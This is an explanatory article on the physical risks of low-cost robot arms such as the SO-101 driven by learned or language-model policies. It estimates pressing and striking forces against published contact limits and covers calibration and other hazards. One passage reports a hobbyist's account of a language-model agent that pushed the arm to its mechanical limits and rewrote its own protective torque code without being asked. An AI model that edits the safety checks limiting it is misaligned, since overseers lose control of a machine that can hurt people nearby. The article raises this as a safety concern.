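# Physical risks of open-source low-cost robots driven by language model policies

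## What the kits are and how a policy moves them

A low-cost robot kit is a set of motors, electronics and 3D-printed parts, often costing a few hundred dollars, that a buyer assembles into a working robot and runs with open-source software. These kits are now a common starting point for robot learning, in which a program learns movements from recorded examples instead of following hand-written rules. Training produces a policy, a model that turns camera images, joint positions and usually an instruction into motor commands. A policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, which already relates pictures to text, is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). Hobbyists, schools and laboratories download these policies from public sites and run them on robot arms that sit on ordinary tables, within reach of the people using them.

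### The SO-101 arm and the LeRobot software

The SO-101 is the most widely used arm of this type. TheRobotStudio designed it with Hugging Face, the company that runs a large public hub for AI models and datasets. It succeeds the SO-100 of 2024. *Hugging Face Launches the SO-101, an Upgraded Low-Cost 3D-Printable Autonomous Robot Arm* lists the changes as better wiring, easier assembly and new motors in the hand-moved arm. The two designs are similar enough that LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robot software, drives both with the same code.

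Most owners who train policies build two arms. A person moves the leader arm by hand to give demonstrations, and the powered follower arm copies it and later runs the policy alone. Hugging Face's official build guide, *SO-101*, specifies six Feetech STS3215 servos for the follower. A servo combines a motor, gears, an angle sensor and a small controller in one housing. Five turn the base, shoulder, elbow and wrist (which has two joints), and the sixth closes the gripper. Each motor in the follower turns 345 times for one turn of the joint, which makes the joint slow and strong. The leader's motors turn fewer times per joint turn, except at the shoulder lift, so the arm can hold up its own weight but a person can still move it by hand.

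An owner cannot tell how strong an arm is from its model name alone and has to read the label on the motor. The seller Waveshare pairs the SO-100 with 7.4-volt servos and the SO-101 with 12-volt servos that have about 50% more torque. Pakronics' *SO-ARM100 Low-Cost AI Arm Kit* offers both voltages under the older name.

Parts for one SO-101 follower arm cost about $120–150, according to *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026), a simulated test suite for the arm. Ready-built arms cost more. The software developer Bercik paid $415 for a preassembled kit with a wrist camera (*Getting out of the way*, 2026).

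There seems to be no public count of arms in use. In September 2025 XLeRobot, a project that builds a wheeled two-armed robot from these parts, wrote that the seller Wowrobo had sold more than 5,000 SO-101 arms. XLeRobot sells its own kit through Wowrobo, so the number comes from a business partner, and it leaves out all other sellers and everyone who printed their own arms. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Alibert et al., 2026) reports over 16,000 public datasets from about 2,200 contributors by September 2025, with about 9,100 of them recorded on an SO-100 or SO-101. Hickok sampled 976 LeRobot datasets on 26 October 2026 and found that 57% named one of the two arms. The dataset figures measure uploads, and one owner can upload dozens of datasets, but they make it unlikely that only hundreds of arms are in use.

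### Stronger and mobile platforms

LeRobot also runs much larger machines. Every robot it supports answers to the same few calls: connect, read an observation, send an action, disconnect. Hugging Face's *Robots*, the reference for these drivers, promises that a recording script or policy written against them works with any supported arm unchanged. That is convenient, and it also means that someone who learned on a desktop arm can move to a far stronger robot without learning much that is new. (The policy's weights are another matter, since a model trained on one body rarely suits another.)

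The prices below come from Cadene and colleagues, who include only kits with a public parts list. Their price of €225 for an SO-100 or SO-101 seems to cover both the leader arm and the follower arm.

| Platform | Body | Approximate cost | What the software commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-100, SO-101 | desktop arm | €225 | joint positions |
| Koch v1.1 | desktop arm | €670 | joint positions |
| LeKiwi | SO-type arm on a three-wheeled base | €230 | joint positions, wheel speeds |
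| ALOHA | two larger arms | €21,000 | joint positions |
| OpenArm | seven-joint arm with gripper | – | joint positions with stiffness and damping |
| reBot B601 | six-joint arm with gripper | – | joint positions with stiffness and damping |
| Reachy 2 | two arms and a head, optional mobile base | – | joint targets, sent over a network |
| Unitree G1 | walking humanoid | – | joint positions with stiffness and damping, every 4 ms |

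OpenArm and the reBot B601 use Damiao motors, which accept a stiffness and a damping value along with each target position. A low stiffness lets the joint yield when something blocks it. OpenArm's driver can also read torque from every motor, which gives its software a direct sign of contact that the SO-101 lacks at the gripper. This finer control comes with a stronger arm, so a carelessly chosen stiffness value can do more harm.

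A desktop arm endangers only what comes within its reach, but a robot on wheels can carry its arm to a person who never approached it. A walking robot can also fall, including when someone cuts its power. Both are realistic projects for hobbyists. XLeRobot's two-armed kit sold for $579 without battery or cart, and Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) describes an open walking platform with about $2,500 of parts.

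### From an instruction to a movement

The owner of an SO-101 can tell it to pick up a red cube with a single typed command, using the tools described in Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026). The command specifies a checkpoint on the hub (a trained policy's saved weights, configuration and normalisation statistics), the arm's USB port, two cameras, the instruction and a running time of 30 seconds.

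The software then collects an observation. In Hickok's set-up, this consists of one image from an overhead camera, one from a wrist camera, and the current joint positions, with no measurement of touch.

The observation and the instruction go into the VLA. Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025), in *SmolVLA*, describe the inside of a small one, with 450 million parameters. A vision encoder compresses each image into 64 tokens, the units that a language model processes. The instruction becomes text tokens and the joint positions become one more. The first 16 layers of a language model combine them all, and a smaller network, the action expert, turns the result into movements. In training, this network receives a demonstrated movement $A$ mixed with random noise $\varepsilon$,

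$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon ,$$

and learns to predict the difference between the two. In use it starts from pure noise and works towards a plausible movement in ten steps.

The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands. SmolVLA's chunk has 50 commands, which take the arm about 1.7 seconds to carry out at 30 commands a second. In Shukor and colleagues' real-robot tests, the policy received a new observation only after the arm had finished the whole chunk. A hand that entered the workspace just after a chunk began would not have affected the commands until that chunk ended.

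In LeRobot's faster arrangement, a policy server computes the next chunk while a robot client is still executing the last one. A client set to request a new chunk once its queue falls below 70% sends a fresh observation after about half a second of movement. The server then needs time to predict the chunk. Cadene and colleagues measured about 0.1 seconds per SmolVLA prediction on a powerful graphics card, 0.7 seconds on a 2021 laptop's graphics processor and 2 seconds on the same laptop's main processor.

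LeRobot converts the policy's normalised outputs back into joint units and sends them to the driver one command at a time. For the SO-101, a command is six labelled numbers, one goal position per joint, with no value for force. The driver can shorten a large jump if the owner has set a relative target limit, and it uses the arm's stored calibration to convert each number into the servo's own position units. It then writes the six goals to the serial bus, a single cable linking the motors, where each servo is addressed by its own number.

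The last stage happens inside the servo, which compares the goal with the reading of its angle sensor and drives the motor to close the gap. In simplified form the drive is

$$u = K_P\,(\theta_{\text{goal}} - \theta) - K_D\,\dot{\theta} ,$$

where $\theta$ is the joint's present angle, $\dot{\theta}$ its speed, and $K_P$ and $K_D$ are fixed gains. The further the joint is from its goal, the harder the motor pushes, and the second term slows it as it gets up speed.

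If something solid blocks the arm, the joint stops, so $\dot{\theta}$ is zero and the damping term vanishes, but the gap to the goal remains and the motor keeps pushing. If the policy keeps sending goals further into the obstacle, the gap widens and the push grows until the motor reaches the maximum its settings allow. The build guide installs no force sensor at the gripper, so there is no measurement of contact force there that could stop the push. The arm keeps pressing until the goal changes, the servo's own overload protection acts or someone cuts the power. An arm waiting for its next chunk of commands looks idle, but its servos are still driving towards the last goal.

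The arm also grips this way. A demonstrator closes the leader's gripper slightly further than the object lets the follower's gripper close, and the resulting gap between the follower's goal and its actual position makes it squeeze the object. An owner therefore cannot forbid all such gaps, because the arm would drop everything it picked up.

### Models that output joint targets and models that call functions

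A VLA outputs joint targets directly, many times a second. A general language model, the kind people use for chat and programming, can also control the same arm. Given a camera image, it calls a function such as "move the gripper to this point" or writes a short program, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles.

Hickok compared several versions of this. In the simplest, the model commanded gripper movements one call at a time. In another, it wrote Python code that found the object in the image, located it in space and computed the joint angles. In the most successful, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol planned the task, called a VLA (Galaxea 0.5) as a tool to grasp the object, and then placed it. This mixed system beat every learned policy on the benchmark, but it was slow. Its median attempt on the real arm took 197 seconds, against 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone, because the arm stood still while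 the language model computed.

The slower route has a safety advantage because a person or a filter can read a program, or refuse a function call, before anything moves, while a chunk from SmolVLA is 300 numbers with no stated purpose. But that advantage disappears if nobody checks. Bercik let coding agents build the control software for an SO-101, and much of the early work went into code that cut the torque when a servo reported an overload. Later, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in control, the gripper pressed on the table almost hard enough to tear the arm from its clamps. The arm stopped before it damaged anything, and the model corrected its own code without being asked. Bercik then left it running overnight with an instruction not to ask whether the workspace was clear, and by morning the blocks were in the right place.

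This is one hobbyist's account, and nobody was hurt, but it shows that a language model with no robot training can push an SO-101 to its mechanical limits. It also shows that the model moving the arm could edit the protective code. A limit stored in the servo protects better, provided the model cannot rewrite that too. Both routes end with a servo receiving a goal position and pushing towards it.

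### Current policies and fine-tuning

SmolVLA remains the usual small VLA for these arms. Larger models include π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, GR00T N1.7 from NVIDIA, and MolmoAct2 from the Allen Institute for AI. NVIDIA pretrained GR00T N1.7 on about 32,000 hours of robot demonstrations and first-person human video, plus about 8,000 hours of simulation. One version of MolmoAct2 was trained further on 38,000 episodes from SO-100 and SO-101 arms, and Hugging Face presents that version as ready to run on them without more training.

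Newer models come out every few months. LeRobot's July 2026 release added VLA-JEPA, EO-1 and EVO1, along with policies that also learn to predict future camera images. The two best learned policies in Hickok's October comparison, Galaxea 0.5 and InternW0-Δ, were newer still. InternW0-Δ models video and action together. Many owners use no language model. ACT, a small policy that learns one task and takes no instructions, dominates the uploads that Cadene and colleagues counted.

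Most of these models need fine-tuning, which means further training on the owner's own demonstrations. Hickok knew of no earlier released policy that could place objects precisely, on spoken-language-style instructions, in a new room with new objects and no extra training. The procedure is simple enough for a weekend:

1. The owner calibrates both arms, fixes the cameras in place and uses the leader to perform the task repeatedly while the software records. Shukor and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task, ten from each of five starting positions.
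2. The owner attaches a sentence that describes the task.
3. A training program adjusts the model until its action chunks resemble the demonstrated ones. For SmolVLA it changes only the action expert. MolmoAct2 fits on one 24 GB graphics card if the owner trains a small set of added weights, and LeRobot can rent a cloud machine for those without a card.
4. The program saves a new checkpoint, which the owner can publish on the hub.

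The number of demonstrations strongly affects how often a policy succeeds. Le Fil Robotique's *De 12 à 200 démonstrations* (2026) summarises an experiment on an SO-101 in which ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts when trained on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 when trained on 100. LeRobot lets the owner watch a policy run, take over with the leader arm when it goes wrong, and add the correction to the training data.

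This kind of fine-tuning trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations. It does not penalize pressing too hard, and a careful demonstrator will rarely record what to do when a child's hand is beside the cube. A policy can therefore become very good at its task without learning anything about people.

### Imprecise actuators, missing force limits and unvetted policies

Low-cost arms move imprecisely. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) lists limited actuator precision, backlash (free play in the gears), delay, jitter and imperfect calibration between the cameras and the arm. A correct command can therefore still put the gripper in the wrong place, and a policy trained on one arm encounters different errors when it runs on another.

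The second problem is that the policy gets no measurement of contact force and doesn't command force either. Any limit on force therefore has to come from the servo's settings, the driver or the power supply, and the owner has to know that those settings exist.

The third is the policy. Anyone can publish a checkpoint, and the command that downloads it also starts the arm. The policy may have been trained on poor data. Among the community datasets that they considered for SmolVLA, Shukor and colleagues found placeholder instructions, instructions as vague as "Hold" or "Up", and some datasets with no instructions. A published success rate is of limited help in judging physical risk because it counts completed tasks, such as putting a cube in a box. Under Hickok's scoring, which is stricter than most, an attempt fails if it knocks other objects out of place, but there is no limit on how hard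 the arm may press.

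## Estimating how badly a given arm can hurt someone

An owner can estimate roughly how hard an arm can press or strike from the motor's datasheet, the arm's plans and a ruler. The estimate should assume that nothing in the policy or the software limits the arm's force or speed. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, applies this rule to factory robots. Its *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) allows a contact test to rely on a force or speed limit only if the limit is a designated safety function. A setting in a hobby servo is not a designated safety function, so the calculations below use the motor's full strength.

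1. List the body parts the arm can reach, including when somebody makes a mistake.
2. For each place where the arm could press on one of them, divide the joint's stall torque $\tau$ (the greatest turning force the motor gives when something blocks it) by the distance $r$ from the joint's axis: $F = \tau / r$.
3. Divide that force by the contact area $A$ to get the pressure: $p = F / A$.
4. For a blow, multiply the joint's top speed $\omega$ by $r$ to get the speed of the moving part, then find its energy: $v = \omega r$ and $E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2$.
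5. Compare the results with the published limits for that body part.

### What an SO-101 can reach

The lengths come from the SO-101's robot description file, as copied into the physics model of IB_Robot, an open-source project that simulates the arm. The shoulder axis is 11.6 cm from the elbow, and the elbow is 13.5 cm from the wrist. The moving jaw turns on an axis about 8.5 cm beyond the wrist and extends about 8 cm further, so the arm reaches roughly 42 cm from the shoulder. *Vision-Based Hand Shadowing for Robotic Manipulation via Inverse Kinematics* (Chiche, Jamme and colleagues, 2026) gives the base's range of rotation as 220°, so the arm can also reach the table on both sides of its base.

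The body parts the arm could hit always include hands and forearms. They also include the face if anyone leans in to see why a grasp failed, and a small child standing at the table may have their face at gripper height. DGUV lists situations worth considering: reaching in on reflex, leaning over to watch, clearing a fault, catching a falling part, and bumping into the arm.

### The published contact limits

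The usual limits on contact force and pressure come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that ISO 10218-2:2025 has absorbed its content. The Danish Technological Institute offers tests against the ISO/TS 15066 limits to show compliance with the newer standard (*Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots*). Both documents concern industrial workplaces, so the limits are a useful reference for a kit at home but have no legal force there.

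They separate clamping, in which the body part has nowhere to go, from impact, in which it can move away. These are the values that DGUV publishes for the regions a desktop arm is most likely to touch:

| Body region | Clamping pressure, N/cm² | Clamping force, N | Allowance for impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | none |
| Face | 110 | 65 | none |
| Neck | 140–210 | 150 | twice the clamping value |
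| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | twice |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | twice |
| Lower arm and wrist | 180–190 | 160 | twice |
| Hand and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | twice |

A contact fails if it exceeds either the pressure limit or the force limit. The pressure limit matters most for edges and corners, while the force limit matters for broad or padded surfaces, which can load deeper tissue without hurting the skin.

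The pressure values mark the onset of pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 100 people until the feeling of pressure turned into pain, and the limit is the third quartile of their results, so about three quarters of the subjects had started to feel pain by that point. The force values come from a review of 180 published sources and mark the start of minor injury, which *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, published by DGUV, illustrates with examples such as swelling or a small bruise. An arm that stays within the limits can therefore still hurt, and one that slightly exceeds them will probably leave a bruise but no lasting damage. The limits were set for working adults, and the table does not adjust them for a child's fingers.

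### The SO-101 pressing on someone

Waveshare lists a stall torque of 30 kg·cm (2.94 N·m) for the 12-volt servo and 19.5 kg·cm (1.91 N·m) for the 7.4-volt version. The table applies the method to three places on the arm. Its last column gives the smallest contact area that keeps the 12-volt arm within the pressure limit. The outstretched arm uses the limit for the face, and the other two places use the lowest limit for the hand.

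| Where the arm presses | Distance from axis | Force at 12 V | Force at 7.4 V | Smallest tolerable area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the base of the jaws, arm outstretched | 35 cm | 8.4 N | 5.5 N | 8 mm² |
| Near the tip of the jaw | 8 cm | 37 N | 24 N | 19 mm² |
| In the fold of the elbow | 3 cm | 98 N | 64 N | 52 mm² |

Every force in the table is below the limit for its body part. Even the 98 N at the robot's elbow is below the 140 N limit for a hand. It's hard to see how an SO-101 could break an adult's arm by pressing on it. Setting the servos to half torque would halve these forces, to 18 N at the jaw tip.

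The figures need some corrections. In *Feetech STS3215 servos has around 1 degree real backlash*, the GitHub user brnikita pressed a lever on the servo against a scale and measured about 35 kg·cm, a sixth more than the stated torque. That would raise the elbow figure to 114 N. The outstretched arm's weight, based on IB_Robot's masses, also adds about 2.5 N when the arm presses down at 35 cm and subtracts the same amount when it pushes up.

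The larger correction is to $r$, which should be the shortest distance between the joint's axis and the line along which the arm pushes. If the arm straightens towards an object directly in front of it, that line passes close to the elbow. With the elbow and wrist 3 cm off the line, the elbow motor can push outwards with the same 98 N that it produces in the fold. As the arm straightens further, the force given by the formula grows without limit, but in practice the printed parts, the gears or the table clamps give way. So 8 N is a fair figure for a sideways swipe or a downward press, but it isn't the most force the arm can exert. Distance from the axis also matters inside the gripper, which squeezes a finger with 98 N at 3 cm from the jaw's axis and 37 N at the tip.

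The gripper can also close far enough to squeeze a finger. *Jaw Closure* (suyang99, 2026) calculates from the XLeRobot version of the gripper that the jaw swings through 97° and closes to a gap of about 7 mm at the tips. Most adult fingers are roughly twice that thick.

Owners can check the static figures by having the arm press on a kitchen scale, with nobody's hand nearby, and multiplying the reading in kilograms by 9.8 to get the force in newtons. A scale is far too slow to measure a blow, which DGUV says should be measured at least 1,000 times a second.

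### Why the contact area decides the outcome

A push of 8.4 N, spread over the 1.4 cm² metal plate that the Mainz researchers used, produces a pressure of 6 N/cm², which is too low to bother anyone. The same push through a 1 mm² point, such as the tip of a screw or a sharp corner on a printed part, produces 840 N/cm², nearly eight times the limit for the face and almost three times the highest limit for a fingertip.

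Edges are a more common problem than points. If the gripper closes on a finger with a straight edge 1 mm wide and 10 mm long, a force of 37 N produces a pressure of about 370 N/cm², above every limit for the hand. In the fold of the elbow, a similar edge 15 mm long would produce about 650 N/cm². Adding a strip of foam or rounding the edge is probably the cheapest safety improvement available to an owner with a 3D printer, and can reduce either pressure by a factor of five or more without changing the motor or the policy.

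The limits are also less informative for sharper contacts. They describe the onset of pain under a small plate with rounded edges, whereas a needle or blade pierces or cuts the skin. A pressure several times over the limit is a reason to remove the sharp part, but the ratio of pressure to limit doesn't predict how deep the wound would be.

### The face and the eyes

The face has the lowest force limit in the table, 65 N, and the limits for the face and skull are no higher for brief impacts. DGUV also asks designers to lay out the workspace to prevent contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse. Where that is impossible, they should make contact rare and measure it. The eyes and larynx have no listed force limit and "must under no circumstances become a point of contact".

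An SO-101 can't meet that condition if people lean over it while it runs. Its 8 N force is far below the 65 N limit for the face, but that limit doesn't cover the eyes, and the gripper has corners that could injure one. Safety glasses are a sensible precaution. Robotics Center's *Safety Guidelines*, a reseller's guide to the stronger OpenArm, requires goggles whenever the arm is running.

### The SO-101 striking someone

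Servo Database's *Feetech ST3215* lists the 12-volt servo's no-load speed as 60° in 0.22 seconds, which agrees with brnikita's measurement of about 46 turns a minute. That is 4.76 radians a second, so a point 35 cm from the shoulder moves at 1.67 m/s. If the shoulder, elbow and wrist all swing the same way at full speed, the tip could in principle exceed 4 m/s. Policies trained on careful demonstrations usually move the arm more slowly, but a bad command can make a servo turn to a distant position at full speed.

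IB_Robot's moving parts add up to 0.49 kg. If all of that mass moved at 1.67 m/s, its kinetic energy would be 0.68 J, a deliberate overestimate. Using each part's real distance from the shoulder lowers the estimate to about 0.27 J, but the gears multiply the inertia of the motor's spinning rotor, which adds back some of the difference.

To turn energy into force, an owner can treat the body part as a spring of stiffness $k$. The arm stops when the spring has absorbed all its energy, so $\tfrac{1}{2} m v^2 = F^2 / 2k$, which gives

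$$F = v\sqrt{mk}.$$

DGUV lists the spring stiffnesses that test devices use to imitate each body region: 75 N/mm for the hand and the face, and 150 N/mm for the forehead. With the full 0.49 kg, the peak forces are:

| Body part | At 1.67 m/s | At 0.25 m/s | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 320 N | 48 N | 280 N |
| Face | 320 N | 48 N | 65 N |
| Forehead | 450 N | 68 N | 130 N |

These are upper estimates because they assume a rigid arm and a body part that can't move away, while printed parts flex and a head gives way. But even with the lower energy of 0.27 J, the blow to the face comes to about 200 N, three times the limit. The SO-101 is therefore more dangerous when it hits someone at speed than when it presses against them, which is easy to miss from its torque alone.

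Slowing the arm down helps a great deal, because the force falls in proportion to speed and the energy with its square. At 0.25 m/s, every figure in the table is below its limit, at least for a blunt contact. That is also the maximum speed for Class I, the weakest class of industrial robot in ISO 10218-1:2025. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) gives the other two conditions as a moving mass of at most 10 kg and a maximum force of 50 N. A robot must meet all three without relying on software limits. The SO-101 is easily light enough, but its top speed is nearly seven times the limit. It pushes sideways with well under 50 N, but can exceed 50 N by a wide margin when the arm straightens.

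A draft ISO standard on contact with moving machinery would add a limit on energy per area. For the mildest group of impacts, the limit would be 0.18 J/cm² over a contact area of at least 0.8 cm², according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. The upper estimate for the SO-101 over that area is 0.85 J/cm² at full speed and about 0.02 J/cm² at 0.25 m/s. The draft covers the body only up to the shoulders, so it sets no limit for the head, and its numbers may change.

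### Stronger arms and falling robots

An owner can estimate how hard OpenArm, a seven-joint arm with Damiao motors, can push from the payloads its makers publish. OpenArm's *General Specifications* gives a peak payload of 6.0 kg, defined as a weight that the arm can raise to its fully outstretched position over three seconds. That means the hand can push up with 59 N while the motors also hold up the arm. The arm can push down harder because its weight adds to the force. If the 5.5 kg that Robotics Center's *OpenArm Technical Documentation* lists for one arm is spread evenly along its length, the downward push is about 110 N.

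That is already above the limit for a face. The force is higher where the arm folds. If the elbow is 30 cm from the load, its motor must supply about 18 N·m to lift 6 kg, and a hand caught 3 cm from the elbow's axis would take about 590 N, four times the limit. The motors may be able to push harder than this, because a payload is only a rating.

| | SO-101, 12 V | OpenArm | Boston Dynamics arm |
|---|---|---|---|
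| Mass | 0.49 kg (moving parts) | 5.5 kg | 8 kg |
| Push when extended | 8 N at 35 cm | 59 N at full stretch | 49 N at 50 cm, continuous |
| Gripper force at the tip | 37 N | – | 130 N |
| Speed used for the sum | 1.67 m/s | 1.67 m/s (assumed) | 10 m/s (maximum) |
| Upper estimate of energy | 0.68 J | 7.7 J | 400 J |

The last column uses Boston Dynamics' *Arm and gripper specifications* for the arm on the company's four-legged robot. That arm is a commercial product, not a hobby kit, but it shows how much energy a fast 8 kg arm can carry. The speed for OpenArm is an assumption, which an owner should replace with a measurement by filming the arm beside a ruler.

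Moving slowly also gives less protection when the arm is heavy. At 0.25 m/s, the same spring formula gives about 160 N on the face for OpenArm, or about 90 N if its mass is spread evenly, and both exceed 65 N. An owner who learned from an SO-101 that slow arms are harmless could therefore be hurt by a slow OpenArm.

A strong arm can also do harm without power. OpenArm's motors turn easily when something pushes on them, and Robotics Center warns in its guide that a held load falls quickly if an emergency stop cuts the power. The arm's nominal payload of 4.1 kg gains 12 J in a 30 cm fall, many times the energy of an SO-101 at full speed. Robotics Center also asks for a clear area of at least one metre by one metre around the base and clear space below the arm.

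For a walking robot, the fall is usually the largest number in the estimate, and no setting in the arms reduces it. The energy is $E = mgh$, where $h$ is the height of the centre of mass. Suppose a robot weighs 30 kg, stands 1.2 m tall and has its mass spread evenly from top to bottom. If it tips over rigidly about its feet, it releases about 180 J, and its head reaches the ground at $\sqrt{3gL}$, where $L$ is its height, or nearly 6 m/s. Someone trapped under the upper end would then carry about half its weight, roughly 150 N, which is above the limits for the chest and the abdomen even before counting the impact.

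### Hazards that the force estimate leaves out

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, warns in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* that even harmless-looking robots with payloads as low as 3 kg "can be used in very dangerous applications". The warning still applies to an SO-101, which lifts far less, because what the gripper holds can be more dangerous than the arm itself.

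**Held tools and objects.** A screwdriver or knife concentrates the arm's few newtons of force on a tiny area. A tool that extends 15 cm past the gripper also raises the speed of the moving end to about 2.7 m/s when only the shoulder moves. An object can also slip out of the gripper mid-swing and fly off, which OSHA counts among projectile hazards. For a first policy, a foam cube is a much safer object than a pair of scissors.

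**Hot liquids.** By the figures above, the outstretched arm can hold about 0.5 kg at stall, and more with its elbow bent, so it is strong enough to hold a small cup of tea. How badly a spill scalds someone depends on the liquid's temperature and amount, which the limits above don't cover. Cutting the power, the obvious response to a trapped finger, may tip the cup over. Cold water in a cup with a lid works just as well for a demonstration.

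**Tipping bases.** Based on the masses in IB_Robot, the outstretched arm's centre of mass is well in front of its base, so without table clamps it can topple under its own weight. A complete arm weighs a little over 0.6 kg and would land with roughly 4.6 J after falling from a table. An arm mounted on a cart can also tip the cart by pushing sideways. For a cart of mass $M$ and half-width $b$, this happens when the arm pushes at height $h$ with a force greater than $Mgb/h$. For a 10 kg cart with wheels 15 cm from its centre and an arm pushing at a height of 80 cm, that is only 18 N.

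In SO-101 kits with a 12-volt follower arm, the leader arm still has 7.4-volt motors and runs on 5 volts. Seeed Studio's *Getting started with SO-ARM100 and SO-ARM101 robotic arm with LeRobot* warns that mixing up the power supplies may burn the motors. Its specification lists the same 5.5 × 2.1 mm plug for both supplies, so the wrong one fits, and it is worth marking each plug and its socket with matching coloured tape.

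Each servo can draw 2.7 A when it stalls, so all six can draw about 16 A, all of which passes through the first connectors in the chain. In *Daisy chaining power and using a 5A 12V power supply seems insufficient*, the GitHub user rabhishek100 calculated that heavy moves would exceed the safe rating of those connectors and make the supply voltage sag. Seeed Studio's supply for the follower delivers 2 A, less than one stalled servo can draw. The small supply probably weakens the arm in practice, but an owner who fits a bigger one to stop the sagging removes that accidental limit and sends more current through the same thin wires.

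**Hot servos.** In brnikita's tests, a servo holding 1 kg at 15 cm settled at 48 °C. One that swung back and forth continuously reached 60 °C after 50 minutes and 71 °C after about 110. Its listed thermal shutdown threshold was 70 °C, but it did not shut down, and brnikita had to stop it by hand. These temperatures make a motor unpleasant to touch. The heat could also soften the servo's mount, which is made of PLA, the usual printing plastic, and PLA starts to soften at around 60 °C. In *Feetech STS3215 Gears Stripped*, Pratkanis (2026) mentions opening a burned-out motor. A smoke alarm is a sensible precaution in a room where an arm holds a pose overnight.

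**Batteries.** Mobile robots and some arms run on batteries. Chiche and colleagues fitted their SO-101 set-up with a 12 V battery for use outside the laboratory. A battery can deliver far more current into a short circuit than a small wall adapter, and a damaged lithium pack can burn on its own after the robot is switched off. A fuse close to the battery protects against short circuits but not against a damaged cell.

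### Injury and incident records

Public records contain very little information about injuries from these kits. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry on LeRobot, *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution*, about a security flaw in the software's policy server. The entry lists physical injury as a possible harm but doesn't report that anyone was hurt. Bercik describes a gripper that nearly tore its arm from the table, also without hurting anyone.

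This could mean that serious injuries are rare or that nobody collects reports of them. The OECD entry is based on news articles, and a finger pinched at home doesn't make the news. Employers often have a duty to report accidents, but hobbyists don't, and a hospital that treats a cut has little reason to record which robot caused it.

The injury rate that can be inferred from a lack of reports depends on how many injuries come to light. Suppose a thorough search found no serious injury among the 5,000 arms that Wowrobo had sold, according to XLeRobot. If every injury came to light, statisticians' "rule of three" would put the rate below 3 in 5,000, or 0.06% of arms, with 95% confidence. If only one injury in a hundred came to light, the same result would be compatible with a rate of up to 6%. Nobody knows what share of injuries actually comes to light. The estimate would also reflect past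 use, when most of these arms were probably used around a single attentive adult, so it would be a poor guide to the risk in a classroom or from a stronger robot running the same software.

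## Calibrating the arm and measuring its position error

Loose gears, flexible parts and weak position control usually leave a low-cost arm's gripper some millimetres from its commanded position. A calibration mistake can leave it tens of centimetres off, but an owner can find and correct that in a few minutes.

### Sources of position error

In brnikita's tests, the SO-101's servo had about one degree of backlash. One degree is 0.0175 radians, so play at the shoulder lets a point 35 cm away move by

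$$350\ \text{mm} \times 0.0175 \approx 6\ \text{mm}.$$

If the arm is straight, the same point is about 23 cm from the elbow and 10 cm from the wrist, so one degree of play in those joints adds another 4 mm and 2 mm. In the worst case, all three joints are off in the same direction and the total is about 12 mm. Gravity usually presses the gears of these joints against one side, which hides the play until the gripper pushes down on something and the load reverses. The base turns about a vertical axis, so gravity doesn't hold its gears against one side, and the gripper can move 6 mm sideways at any time.

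Backlash can also make a joint shake. Hugging Face's *Reachy Mini documentation* describes this shaking in the antennas of a small desktop robot. When an antenna points straight up, its motor keeps correcting back and forth across the free play.

The arm also sags, because a servo can hold up a weight only while its joint rests slightly below the goal. With a gravity torque $\tau$ and a controller stiffness $k_p$, the joint settles at an offset of $\tau / k_p$. *AMBIT* (2026) tested this formula on a humanoid robot, where it predicted the median offset of the arm joints to within 13%. The median error at the hand was 10.6 mm and the largest was 24.7 mm. The error remained after the robot stopped moving. Adding the calculated gravity torque to the commands roughly halved the joint error. The SO-101 accepts only goal positions, so its owner can't add a torque to the commands.

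An arm with a stiffer controller sags less but shakes more easily. TKDRYU104, in *SO-100 Follower*, reported that an SO-100's wrist kept turning by itself, and cut the joint's proportional gain from 16 to 4. The spread of the wrist's readings fell by 37%, but the wrist still turned by itself. The wrist carries little weight, so lowering the gain there adds little sag. By the formula above, the same change at the shoulder would make the arm sag four times as far.

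Printed parts also bend. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Design of a low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm*, simulated a 10 N load on their arm, ARMADA. With every link made of PLA, the arm bent by 1.7 mm under a downward load and 2.9 mm under a sideways one. Loose joints between printed parts can cause larger errors. *Telerobotic Operation of Intensive Care Unit Ventilators* (2020) describes a cheap robot that tapped a touchscreen with a repeatability of 7.5 mm, mainly because a printed sleeve fitted loosely on its rod.

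No single correction removes all of these errors. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) models the error from gravity as depending only on the arm's pose, but models joint bending as also depending on the joint's earlier loads. The error also drifts slowly as heat softens the printed mounts and wear loosens the gears. No one seems to have measured how fast an SO-101 drifts, so an owner has to repeat the test described below from time to time.

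A wrong zero position can cause more position error than everything above. If the software's zero for the shoulder joint is off by 5°, a point 35 cm from that joint is off by 31 mm.

### Calibrating an SO-101

Calibration makes a given command correspond to the same joint positions on different arms. The angle sensor in each servo divides a full turn into 4,096 steps, numbered 0 to 4,095. One step moves a point 35 cm from the joint by about half a millimetre, so the sensor's resolution does not limit the arm's accuracy.

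Espejel's *Calibrating the SO-101 Is Hardware QA* explains the three values LeRobot stores for each joint: an offset that links the motor's zero to the robot's, and the lowest and highest positions the joint can reach. The procedure below is combined from several guides.

1. Identify each arm's USB port by unplugging one arm at a time, because the computer may swap the ports after a reconnection. Give each arm a permanent name, which LeRobot uses to find its calibration file.
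2. Move every joint by hand to the middle of its range and press Enter. NVIDIA's *Calibrating the SO-101* asks for special care with the wrist's rolling joint, which uses almost the whole turn of its motor.
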